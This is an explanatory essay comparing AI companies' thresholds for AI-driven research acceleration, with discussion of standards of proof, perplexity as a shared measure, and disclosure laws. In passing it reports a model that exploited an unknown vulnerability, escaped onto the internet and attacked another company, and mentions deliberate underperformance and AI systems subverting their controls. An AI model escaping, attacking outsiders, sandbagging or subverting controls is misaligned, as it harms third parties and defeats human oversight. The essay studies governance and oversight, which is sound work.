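Suppose a company has 300 researchers, 100 of them junior. In the first case, AI takes over the work of all 100 juniors, the company lets them go, and its models improve at the same rate as before. In the second case, all 300 people stay and AI helps them double the rate of progress. In both cases, assume the AI can't do more than the company uses it for.

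| Threshold | Every junior replaced, same progress | Progress doubled, nobody replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, acceleration | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, replacement | No | No |
| Anthropic's 2025 entry-level threshold | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, High | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | No | Probably |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Only if a whole team was junior | No |
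| OpenAI, research intern | Yes | Unclear |
| AI Futures, automated coder | Only if the juniors were the only coders | No |
| AI Futures, progress multiplier | 1 | 2, if AI caused the doubling |

Davidson's percentages would hardly move in either case.

The second case, in which the pace of progress doubles, matters more for safety commitments because people have half as long to test each new level of capability, whether or not AI has replaced anyone. A threshold based only on AI replacing people could go unmet despite this acceleration. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report on similar grounds.

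The first case still carries risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a company with fewer researchers has fewer people to check what its AI does, and that a handful of them could end up controlling dangerous decisions. People who no longer do hands-on work may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. In the example, the company has lost a third of its potential reviewers and most of the people who would have become its senior staff. These losses wouldn't show up in its rate of progress, so a threshold for acceleration should go with a separate measure of how many people still understand the work.

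### Early warning or firm evidence

OpenAI's labels, "leading" and "lagging", describe a trade-off that affects every threshold in the table. If progress runs at five times the 2024 pace for three months, the company makes 15 months' worth of progress before it has confirmed the acceleration. If "several months" means six, it makes two and a half years' worth. If it then needed nine months to build stronger security and didn't slow down in the meantime, its models would advance by almost four more years' worth.

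A leading indicator avoids that delay, but people can disagree for months about whether an agent is a "superhuman research scientist". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this criticism and asks how such an agent would differ from today's systems, which already beat people at some narrow tasks.

Waiting also makes measurements more precise. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, used about a year of recent models. Halving that period, with models arriving at the same pace, makes the error in a fitted slope about 2.8 times as large. If all of the uncertainty came from the recent slope, the interval after six months would have run from roughly 0.8, a slight slowdown, to 4.4.

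A threshold therefore needs a standard of proof as well as a number. Suppose a policy takes effect at a doubling of progress. On METR's figures, a company that acts once it can't rule out a doubling would have to act now. A company that waits for the central estimate to reach 2 would be just short of having to act, and one that waits for the whole interval to lie above 2 would be far from it. Anthropic's policy is closer to the first standard, because it lets the company count progress that it expects.

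The harm a false alarm would do should decide which standard to use. Extra monitoring and a security upgrade are worth having even if the alarm is wrong, so a company can introduce them on weak evidence. Halting development because of a false alarm would do much more harm, so it calls for better evidence. OpenAI partly follows this pattern. It describes High as an early milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security needed for Critical. It also tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026 on preliminary evidence that the model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. But the gap between High and Critical for self-improvement is very wide, and an intermediate level at twice the 2024 rate of progress would give the company a threshold to act on before Critical.

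### Thresholds that outsiders can check

Before Astra, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity had already proved hard to apply to another of its models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the model had exploited an unknown vulnerability, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Experts still couldn't tell whether it had crossed the threshold, which requires working attacks "of all severity levels" on many well-protected systems. One expert thought a model might need to gain deep control of an operating system to qualify. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much better how it worked.

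Outsiders had at least learned what the model did, but they usually see far less of a company's research, so a threshold for self-improvement has to be more precise. Two outsiders working separately from the published definition and data should agree on whether it has been crossed. A definition based on acceleration would have to specify the benchmarks, the baseline period, which models count, whether models are dated by the end of training or by release, how to treat cheating, and the standard of proof.

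The definition also needs someone other than the developer to apply it, because the developer has a commercial interest in the result, especially when a positive result means halting development. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI had outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance when it assessed GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement.

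Outside evidence can be decisive even when a company's own case is weak. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 if it had seen only the company's report. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field indicated that the model couldn't do the work. Both kinds of evidence work best for a model that is already public and are of little use for one that a company uses only internally.

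In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that every developer could share. Pachocki had called for one in an essay on 22 November, A News reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI suggested basing common thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

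perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models reliably.

Perplexity is a single number that a computer can calculate, but a perplexity threshold would not hold all models to the same standard because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models find a passage equally likely, with a total log-probability of −500. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Developers could fix this by averaging over characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

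InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but the values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also measures how capable a model is, not how much of the work AI did. A regulator could use it to decide when to demand better monitoring, but not to establish that AI had begun to build its own successors.

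### What the law requires companies to disclose

OpenAI's May governance framework (2026) addresses two sets of rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Neither requires a developer to publish the share of its R&D done by AI.

The California law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. A company with an AI R&D threshold would therefore have to describe it, but the company chooses the threshold and how to measure it. Developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The European code lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities developers should consider when they assess risks. Companies that sign the code report their assessments to the EU's AI Office, and the public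 may see only a summary.

Anthropic made its most consequential disclosure in the filing for its stock-market listing. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about important risks, which can include faster AI progress. But investors' interests differ from the public's, and private companies don't have this duty.

OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's November proposal left open how anyone would enforce capability limits and what governments would do. Hours before that proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had presented ideas for legislation on the pace of AI development.

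A disclosure law could start with numbers that companies already have. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect four of them confidentially: how computing power is divided, the capital share of R&D spending, how often AI makes or informs high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. Publishing even industry totals could expose a company's plans, because there are only a few large developers and each could subtract its own figures to learn a good deal about its rivals. A government might therefore have to publish ranges or delay publication by several months.
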